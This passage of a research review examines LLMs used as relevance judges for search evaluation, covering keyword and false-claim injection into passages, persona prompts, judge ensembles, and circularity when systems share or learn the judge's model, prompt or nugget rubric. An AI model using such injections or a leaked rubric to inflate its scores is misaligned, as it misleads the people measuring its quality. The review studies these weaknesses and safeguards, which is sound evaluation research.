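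With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 gave a 3 to about 26% of the random-word passages that contained the whole query. It made fewer errors with the two longer prompts. Every model made more errors on the real passages, although GPT-4 mostly gave them a 1, which is easier to defend because a passage that repeats the query can seem related to it. GPT-4o was among the most resistant models, especially with random words. GPT-4 made more errors when the random passages were longer, but length had no consistent effect on the other models.

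The researchers also began each passage with the false claim that it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. This worked less well than adding query words. All the larger models except Cohere's Command-R+ still gave every passage of random words a 0.

A good kappa doesn't rule out these errors. Judges that agreed more with the assessors generally made smaller errors when query words were added, with a correlation of −0.68 between kappa and error size across the combinations of model and prompt. But the shortest prompt had a good kappa and was still much more vulnerable to added words. A team could check its own judge by adding queries to a few dozen irrelevant passages.

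In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that inserting the query raised the false positive rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B.

### Separating the words from the answer

Yu and colleagues tested the query's words separately from its meaning. They took passages that both the assessors and the model had graded 0 and added one sentence at the beginning. For "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence gave the answer without using either main word, by saying that "orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size. Another used both words but said only that they appeared together as an example of word grouping. The third version was the query itself.

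| Added sentence | Result |
|---|---|
| An answer without the query's words | Most models gave a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3 |
| The query's words without an answer | Gemma's grades were about as high as for a real answer, while Qwen mostly stayed at 0 |
| The query itself | Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant |

A passage with one useful sentence and a lot of irrelevant text fits the definition of a 2, an answer buried in other material. The lack of 3s for real answers is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to recognise meaning than Yu and colleagues suggest. Only the 1s are clearly too low, and "orange cyprinids" would puzzle many readers too. Gemma failed more seriously by giving top grades to passages that repeated the question without answering it.

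Few real passages contain a searcher's exact query, so these tests probably exaggerate the problem. But keyword search often retrieves passages that share words with the query and don't answer it. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes an error of this kind with unedited text. A model selecting papers for a review of open-source software communities accepted a case study on diabetes because it mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. This single example doesn't show how often such errors happen.

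The effect on system rankings seems limited. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues followed up the word-insertion study in *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*. They again found that query words influenced the judges, but the judges still ranked systems very similarly to human assessors. When capable models and people both found a statistically significant difference between two systems, they always agreed on which was better. However, the models sometimes missed meaningful improvements, and they may favour traditional search systems over neural ones. Keyword matching could explain such a preference, since traditional systems tend to return passages that contain the query's words.

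### Do judges find the text that assessors highlighted?

A judge can give the right label for the wrong reason. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) investigated this in *LLMs as Assessors*, using a collection of Wikipedia articles in which assessors had highlighted all the text relevant to each query. The models first labelled whole articles as relevant or not. The table shows how often they were right on the 2009 queries, using the non-relevant articles that search systems had ranked highest.

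| Judge model | Relevant articles | Non-relevant articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 81% |

Llama was far too lenient, but the two OpenAI models rejected about four in ten relevant articles. So not all models are too lenient, at least when they judge long documents that may have only a short relevant part.

In a separate task, the models had to copy out the relevant parts of articles that the assessors had marked as relevant. The results depended on which six examples the prompt included. For the 2009 queries, 58% to 62% of the text GPT-4.1-mini selected was also in the assessors' highlights, and it found 67% to 81% of what they had highlighted. Llama found up to 71%, but largely by selecting too much. With the examples that gave this result, it copied out over half of the article in about 81% of cases.

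Both models did worse when the relevant text was in several places. With one set of examples, GPT-4.1-mini's precision (the share of its selected text that the assessors had also highlighted) fell from 62% for a single block of text to 50% for scattered passages. Precision also tended to be low when only a small part of a long article was relevant.

It's hard to say how good these figures are without knowing how closely two people's highlights would match. The test also doesn't fully settle whether a judge is right for the right reason, because the models selected text in a separate request. Their selections therefore don't show which words led to the original label.

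Saha and colleagues also found only a weak link between query words and Llama's errors. Among the highly ranked non-relevant articles, the correlation between Llama's relevance score and BM25's keyword score was 0.26 for the 2009 queries and 0.28 for the 2010 queries. This result is compatible with that of Alaofi and colleagues, although Saha and colleagues present it as contrary. Articles that search systems rank highly mostly contain the query's words already, so differences in keyword overlap are too small to explain much of Llama's error. Alaofi and colleagues added the words to passages directly, which is a better test of cause and effect.

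### Giving the judge a persona

Relevance depends partly on who is judging, so some researchers have told the model to act as a particular person. Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues added such an instruction to the UMBRELA prompt. Some personas matched the query or its subject, while others were deliberately mismatched, such as a designer of nightclub interiors for a query about whether teachers should tell parents about state testing. They also used two personas, a fact-checker and a professional search rater, for every query.

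The table compares Kendall's tau against the assessors' ranking with and without personas. The ranges cover eight versions of the persona instruction.

| Judge model | 2020: no persona | 2020: personas | RAG 2024: no persona | RAG 2024: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86–0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90–0.92 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92–0.96 |
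| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.94 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83–0.97 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74–0.82 |

With a persona, the larger models' labels and overall system rankings mostly stayed close to those produced without one. GPT-4o was more sensitive than the others, and its labels usually moved away from the assessors'. No persona improved its agreement with the assessors on more than 26% of the 2024 queries. Every persona made LLaMA-3.1-8B's rankings worse. On the 2020 data, personas moved a system by an average of 5.2 places in the 8B model's ranking, compared with 0.8 in the 70B version's.

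The improvements don't seem to come from the persona's expertise. For Qwen-2.5-72B on the 2020 queries, a deliberately mismatched professional profile raised agreement with the assessors on 74% of queries, more than any other persona. The two kinds of subject expert raised it on 63% and 69%.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, used personality traits instead of jobs. They wrote instructions for high and low levels of five traits and tested them on five models. The most reliable instruction, for low agreeableness, was to be blunt and sceptical. It raised kappa slightly for every model and dataset. On the LLMJudge data, for example, DeepSeek-V3's kappa rose from 0.275 to 0.308.

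The simplest explanation is that a sceptical judge is stricter, which offsets some of the usual leniency. Rude prompts had a similar effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The low-agreeableness instruction could lower agreement for a judge that is already too strict. Chen and colleagues measured labels and confidence but not system rankings, so their results don't show whether low agreeableness would improve a comparison of search systems.

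They also asked the models to rate their confidence in each label from 0 to 100. Most models, especially the larger ones, were too confident in their wrong labels. An instruction to be careless and unstructured (low conscientiousness) reduced this overconfidence in all 24 comparisons, but also made the models less confident in their correct labels.

### Formats and models these experiments didn't cover

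Nearly all of these experiments used direct prompts, and none altered passages for a nugget judge or a full G-Eval-style judge. A nugget judge might be less affected by added query words, since "do goldfish grow" doesn't state any of the facts on the list. But a judge that grades passages against questions could still give credit for words they share.

None of the experiments tested a 2026 frontier model either. Some errors by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the newer versions of Gemini Flash suggest that recent models still rely too much on keywords, but they don't show how often adding query words to a passage would lead a current frontier model to give it a high grade.

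### Combining and calibrating judges

One proposed remedy is to combine several judges so that their separate errors partly cancel. *JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) combined three small models, each with a different prompt, on the LLMJudge test set. It used the majority grade, or the average when all three disagreed.

| Judge | Kappa, four grades | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, criteria prompt | 0.08 | 0.93 |
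| Gemma-7B, Bing prompt | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, two-step prompt | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| All three combined | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, prompt asking for an explanation | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Using only small open models, the combination did about as well as GPT-4o on labels and better on rankings. But it was barely better than Llama alone on labels, and the gain in tau is equivalent to ordering a few more pairs of systems correctly. UMBRELA with GPT-4o also had a higher kappa, 0.29, on the same test set. Rahmani and colleagues used only this dataset, with 25 queries, so the small gains may not carry over to other datasets.

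Combining judges doesn't remove an error they share, so if every judge is lenient, their majority will be too. The three models together gave a 2 or 3 to 1,735 passages, while the assessors gave those scores to 1,185.

Calibration can correct a shared error because it uses human labels to learn how the judge's grades relate to the assessors'. Chen and colleagues collected grades and confidence ratings from a model under each of the ten personality instructions and without one. They trained a classifier to predict the assessors' grades from these 22 numbers. For training they used 10% of the human labels in a sample from the 2021 Deep Learning track, or about 430 passages, and they tested the classifier on the other 90%.

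With the UMBRELA prompt, the classifier raised GPT-4o-mini's kappa to 0.37, from 0.34 for the best single personality. Llama-3-8B improved more, from 0.11 to 0.26. Without the confidence ratings, the kappas fell to 0.35 and 0.25, so the ratings helped a little even though the models were overconfident.

This takes 22 model calls per passage instead of one. The comparison also favours the classifier, because it was trained on human labels and the single personalities were not. Some of the gain probably comes from learning how strict the assessors were, and a team might get much of it by calibrating one judge's grades to human labels.

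Human labels may be most useful for queries that language models judge badly. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) grouped query-passage pairs from 2019 and 2020 by meaning and compared labels from four models, including GPT-4o, with those from human assessors. The disagreements were concentrated in certain groups, most often for queries that asked for a definition, concerned policy or were ambiguous. Ambiguous queries may also need a second human assessor, because people disagree about what those searchers wanted.

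## Tests in which the judge and the system share a model or a rubric

Many search systems now end with a reranking step, in which a language model reads the top passages and reorders them. If the same model or a similar one then judges the results, the score partly measures how often the two agree, including when both are wrong. Researchers call this problem circularity. It is barely visible in the TREC 2024 figures because few systems in that track contained anything like the judge.

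Suppose an assessor gives goldfish passages A, D and B a 3, a 2 and a 1. A judge that is too generous to on-topic passages gives B a 2 and D a 1. System 1 returns the passages in the assessor's order. System 2 reranks them with the judge and returns A, B, D. These are their nDCG scores:

| | Assessor's grades | Judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| System 1: A, D, B | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| System 2: A, B, D | 0.97 | 1.00 |

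System 2 makes the same mistakes as the judge, and each one raises its score, so averaging over many queries doesn't cancel them out.

Faggioli and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 and suggested two reasons why it might not matter. The judge might be too expensive to run inside a search system, or it might have information that the system lacks. They also noted that the first reason is weak, because a system can still use an expensive model if it only has to rerank a few passages.

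### Soboroff's ceiling

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, makes the most general case against model judges. Soboroff works on TREC at NIST but wrote the article in a personal capacity. The argument has three steps:

1. A search system and a judge both predict which documents are relevant, so "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem". Anyone who trusted a model to judge relevance would simply use it as the search system.
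2. Every score measures how close a system comes to the answer key. A ranking that puts the key's relevant documents first gets the highest possible score, and nothing can beat it.
3. A system that is better than the key must disagree with it somewhere, and each disagreement costs points.

Human labels also set a ceiling on measured performance. Soboroff accepts this because the aim of search has always been to match what a person would choose. When a model is the judge, the ceiling is that model's ability when it made the labels. A better model released later would find relevant passages that the old one had missed or rejected, and would lose points for them.

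The ceiling limits the top score more than it affects the ranking. In the example above, the judge gives System 1 only 0.97 although its order is right, but a system that returned B, D, A would get 0.87 and still rank below it. The better system loses only when the judge's errors favour another system, either because that system shares them or for some other reason.

Soboroff also allows exceptions. A model can write the answer key if it has more information about relevance than the systems do, for instance from training on human labels for the same queries. Model labels may also be good enough as noisy training data, and a model could help catch assessors' mistakes.

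### The case for model labels

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, which Soboroff co-wrote with seven others, appeared two months later and takes the opposite position. It cites Soboroff's objection and responds, "We let empirical analyses have the last word."

The TREC 2024 study was motivated by the demands of human labeling, which requires pay, clear guidelines, coordination and constant quality checks. The published Bing experiments were promising but relied on an old collection and a private model, and the TREC 2024 study addressed both limitations. UMBRELA's labels ranked the runs much as the assessors' labels did, so the study concludes that they "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring a run's average effectiveness.

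The study is presented as an initial look, and its claim covers only TREC-style evaluations. Within those limits, it is fair evidence that model labels can rank systems at least to some degree. But it doesn't report separate results for systems that use UMBRELA or something close to it, where circularity would appear.

### Clarke and Dietz's experiment

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply with data from the same track. They first point out that weak systems inflate Kendall's tau, because any judge can tell them from strong ones. Tau was 0.89 over all 75 runs in their analysis, but only 0.51 among the 20 runs that the assessors scored highest.

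Clarke's team had also entered a run, uwc1, built to exploit a model judge. The team pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them with a direct prompt, and then had it compare the top-graded passages in pairs. The run came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors'. The team did this without UMBRELA's exact prompt, using one that Faggioli and colleagues had published.

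Clarke and Dietz then simulated a track in which every team reranks with the judge. They sorted the passages in each run by UMBRELA's official grades, kept the original order among ties, and scored the new runs twice, once with UMBRELA's labels and once with the assessors'. The table shows tau between the two rankings of systems.

| Runs compared | Original runs | Reranked with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
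| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Twelve of the reranked runs had almost perfect scores under UMBRELA (above 0.95), but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under the assessors' labels.

The inflated scores are convincing, but the fall in tau is harder to interpret. Reranking every run by the same grades makes the runs more alike, and close scores are hard to rank with only 27 queries, whoever assigns the labels. Some of the fall would therefore happen without circularity. The −0.40 comes from only ten pairs of runs. At the top of the table, agreement was already poor before the reranking and got only slightly worse. The simulation is also the extreme case, because the reranker and the judge agreed on every passage.

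Reranking did improve the runs, which consistently scored higher under the assessors' labels afterwards. When Clarke's team reranked the track's baseline run with another direct prompt, the run rose from ninth to fourth under those labels. Developers therefore have a good reason to put judge-like models into their systems. UMBRELA may judge these future systems badly even if it ranked most of the 2024 systems correctly.

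### Rankers built on language models

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether judges favour such systems when nobody has copied the judge. They used several language models to rerank the top 100 BM25 results for the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning queries. For comparison, they built "oracle" rankings from the assessors' labels, one in perfect order and five with deliberate errors. Google's Gemini models then judged the passages with the UMBRELA prompt. The table gives nDCG@10 for some of the 2019 rankings.

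| Ranking | Assessors' labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Pairwise prompts, FLAN-UL2 | 0.734 | 0.928 |
| Pairwise prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle, perfect order | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle, best and worst results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

The perfect oracle is far ahead when rankers are scored with the assessors' labels, but it falls behind every ranker built on a language model when they are scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias.

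This result is good evidence that the rankers and the judge have something in common, but weaker evidence that the judge is wrong. The oracle's high score is also circular, because it is scored with the same labels that produced it. Academics who relabelled passages from the same 2019 track reached only about 0.81 under the original labels. A new group of assessors would probably also give the oracle a lower score, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would rank it below the language models.

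On the 2020 queries, the FLAN-UL2 ranker scored slightly higher than the Gemini ranker under the assessors' labels (0.718 to 0.699), but the difference was not significant. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the Gemini ranker scored higher (0.933 to 0.917), and the difference was significant. Both rankers used the same pairwise method, so a bias toward the judge's own model family is a plausible explanation, though this is only one pair of systems.

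### Text written by language models

A judge might also favour passages that a language model wrote. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, 1,000 from each of the assessors' four grades. Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly more low grades, so there was no sign of favouritism. Putting the rewritten text into the perfect oracle ranking didn't significantly change the ranking's score either. The test used only one rewriter and one judge, and it assumed that rewriting doesn't change relevance, based on human checks in an earlier study.

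G-Eval had reported the opposite for summaries. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score news summaries that annotators had already compared, some written by freelance writers and some by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's summaries got the higher average even in the group where people preferred the human ones. However, the averages all lay within about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and the annotators barely agreed with each other, with an agreement of 0.07 on a measure where 0 is chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that such summaries may be hard to tell apart, or that GPT-4 judges summaries by the same criteria that GPT models use when writing them.

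In Balog and colleagues' test, Gemini changed the wording of a passage but was meant to keep its facts, and the judge decided whether those facts answered a query. In G-Eval's test, the freelancers and GPT-3.5 each chose what to include and how to arrange it, and GPT-4 scored the quality of the result. A judge's taste can affect a quality score much more than a relevance judgment. Balog and colleagues' finding is therefore the better guide for labelling passages, while G-Eval's is closer to the case of a model scoring a RAG system's finished answers.

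### What happens when the nuggets leak

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a system has seen the nugget rubric used to judge it. Nugget rubrics had seemed to avoid circularity because the judge checks for specific facts that the system hasn't seen.

The experiment used 19 report requests from TREC's NeuCLIR track. For most requests, assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets, each a question with its accepted answers, without help from a language model. The judge was Auto-ARGUE, a program that uses Llama-3.3-70B to check which nuggets each sentence of a report contains and whether the cited documents support the sentence. It produces four measures: the share of nuggets covered, the number of nuggets per sentence, the share of sentences with a nugget, and the share of citations that support their sentences.

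Crucible, the system under test, writes its own list of nuggets, looks for them in the retrieved documents and builds a report from the sentences it finds. Dietz and colleagues compared it with GPT-Researcher, a strong 2024 entry called BulletPoints, and GINGER, which also works from nuggets but was designed for a different track. They then gave Crucible access to more and more of the evaluation.

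| What Crucible had | Result |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of what Auto-ARGUE measures | Scores 16% to 100% above GINGER's |
| The judge's citation prompt, used to discard sentences | Citation support up 18% to 20% |
| The judge's nugget prompt, used the same way | Sentences with a nugget up 3% to 7%, but usually fewer nuggets covered |
| The assessors' nuggets | Nuggets covered up 44% to 59% |
| The assessors' nuggets and the prompts | 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures |

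The first row is the weakest evidence, because Crucible and GINGER differ in many ways besides knowledge of the evaluation. The other rows use the basic version of Crucible as a proper control. Dietz and colleagues repeated the comparisons with short, medium and long reports.

The experiment has no human scores for the reports. The team did read two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from a version with leaked prompts and nuggets, but couldn't agree which had more relevant facts. One member trusted the citations more in the second report, so part of the gain from the prompts may be real. Dietz and colleagues don't regard the near-perfect scores as a real achievement, and there is little reason to, since the system had the nuggets used to grade it.

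Those scores also don't show that a system could guess the assessors' nuggets. Crucible did generate some of them by itself, such as the amount a court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, but the paper doesn't report how often this happens on new topics. In RAGTIME, a 2025 TREC track, better guesses raised the share of nuggets covered from 0.27 to 0.33, still far below 0.97.

The same year's results for citations are more worrying. In RAGTIME, filtering sentences with Auto-ARGUE's own prompt raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and Auto-ARGUE's scores no longer distinguished the team's methods. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but this difference would be expected if the filter mainly removed errors that the judge could detect.

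### Why a known rubric stops measuring quality

A rubric lists only a sample of the facts that would be useful in a report. Suppose 40 facts would be useful and the rubric lists 10 of them. A system that hasn't seen the rubric and covers 24 of the 40 facts will cover about 6 of the 10, so its score of 0.6 is a fair estimate of its coverage. A system built around the rubric can score 1.0 by covering only those 10 facts, which is misleading because it has covered just a quarter of the useful content, even though every label the judge assigned is correct.

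This can happen without anyone cheating. If a language model wrote the rubric from the query, a system that asks a similar model what a good answer should cover will get much of the same list. The system then loses no points for omitting facts that both models overlooked.

Systems can exploit a direct prompt more easily than a nugget judge's prompt, which is of limited use without the nugget list, as the modest gains from the nugget prompt suggest. UMBRELA has no list, so anyone with the public prompt and access to the model can predict nearly every label and sort the results accordingly. G-Eval-style scoring should have the same weakness, since its steps and probabilities also come from the model, but none of these experiments tested it. A rubric that people write and keep private gives the judge information that the systems lack, which is Soboroff's condition for accepting a model's labels.

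### Safeguards, and which ones have evidence

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Principles and Guidelines for the Use of LLM Judges*, lists 14 ways in which model judges can mislead and proposes a safeguard for each. It uses data to demonstrate only one of the 14, circularity, with the same reranking simulation as Clarke and Dietz. Most of the safeguards are sensible but still need to be tested.

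One remedy is to use different models for the system and the judge, either by reserving a model family for evaluation or by taking a majority vote among several judges and leaving out any related to the system. Valence, an AI coaching company, separates the two roles and calibrates its judge on human labels, but the paper gives no figures for the effect. Balog and colleagues' results suggest that using different models won't be enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored rankers built on the older T5 models above the oracle, although Gemini and T5 both come from Google.

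The evidence for hiding the judge's prompt and rubric is indirect. *Insider Knowledge* shows that scores rise when the prompt and rubric leak, which is a good reason to keep them secret but does not prove that a secret rubric measures quality well. Secrecy also conflicts with Balog and colleagues' advice to publish the exact model, prompt and settings so that others can repeat the work. A reasonable compromise is to run submissions on a shared platform where developers never see the judge, as TREC's Auto-Judge track already does.

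Human-made nuggets help only if a model can't predict them. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* calls for lists that a model could not regenerate from the query alone. This also supports Dietz's objection to nuggets drafted by a model. The 2025 guidelines describe a simple check in which a model guesses the nuggets, the guesses replace the real list, and the evaluator measures how much the ranking of systems changes. *Insider Knowledge* tested the worst case, a perfect guess, so it is still unknown how hard an ordinary human-made list is to predict.

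Fresh human labels have the strongest supporting evidence. The guidelines propose a yearly competition in which teams submit search systems, judges and deliberately altered documents, and people label the new results. Assessors should work without seeing the model's grades, or the organisers should plant some wrong grades to check whether they notice. A small amount of labelling can be enough. Assessors' labels for 27 queries moved uwc1 from fifth place to 28th.
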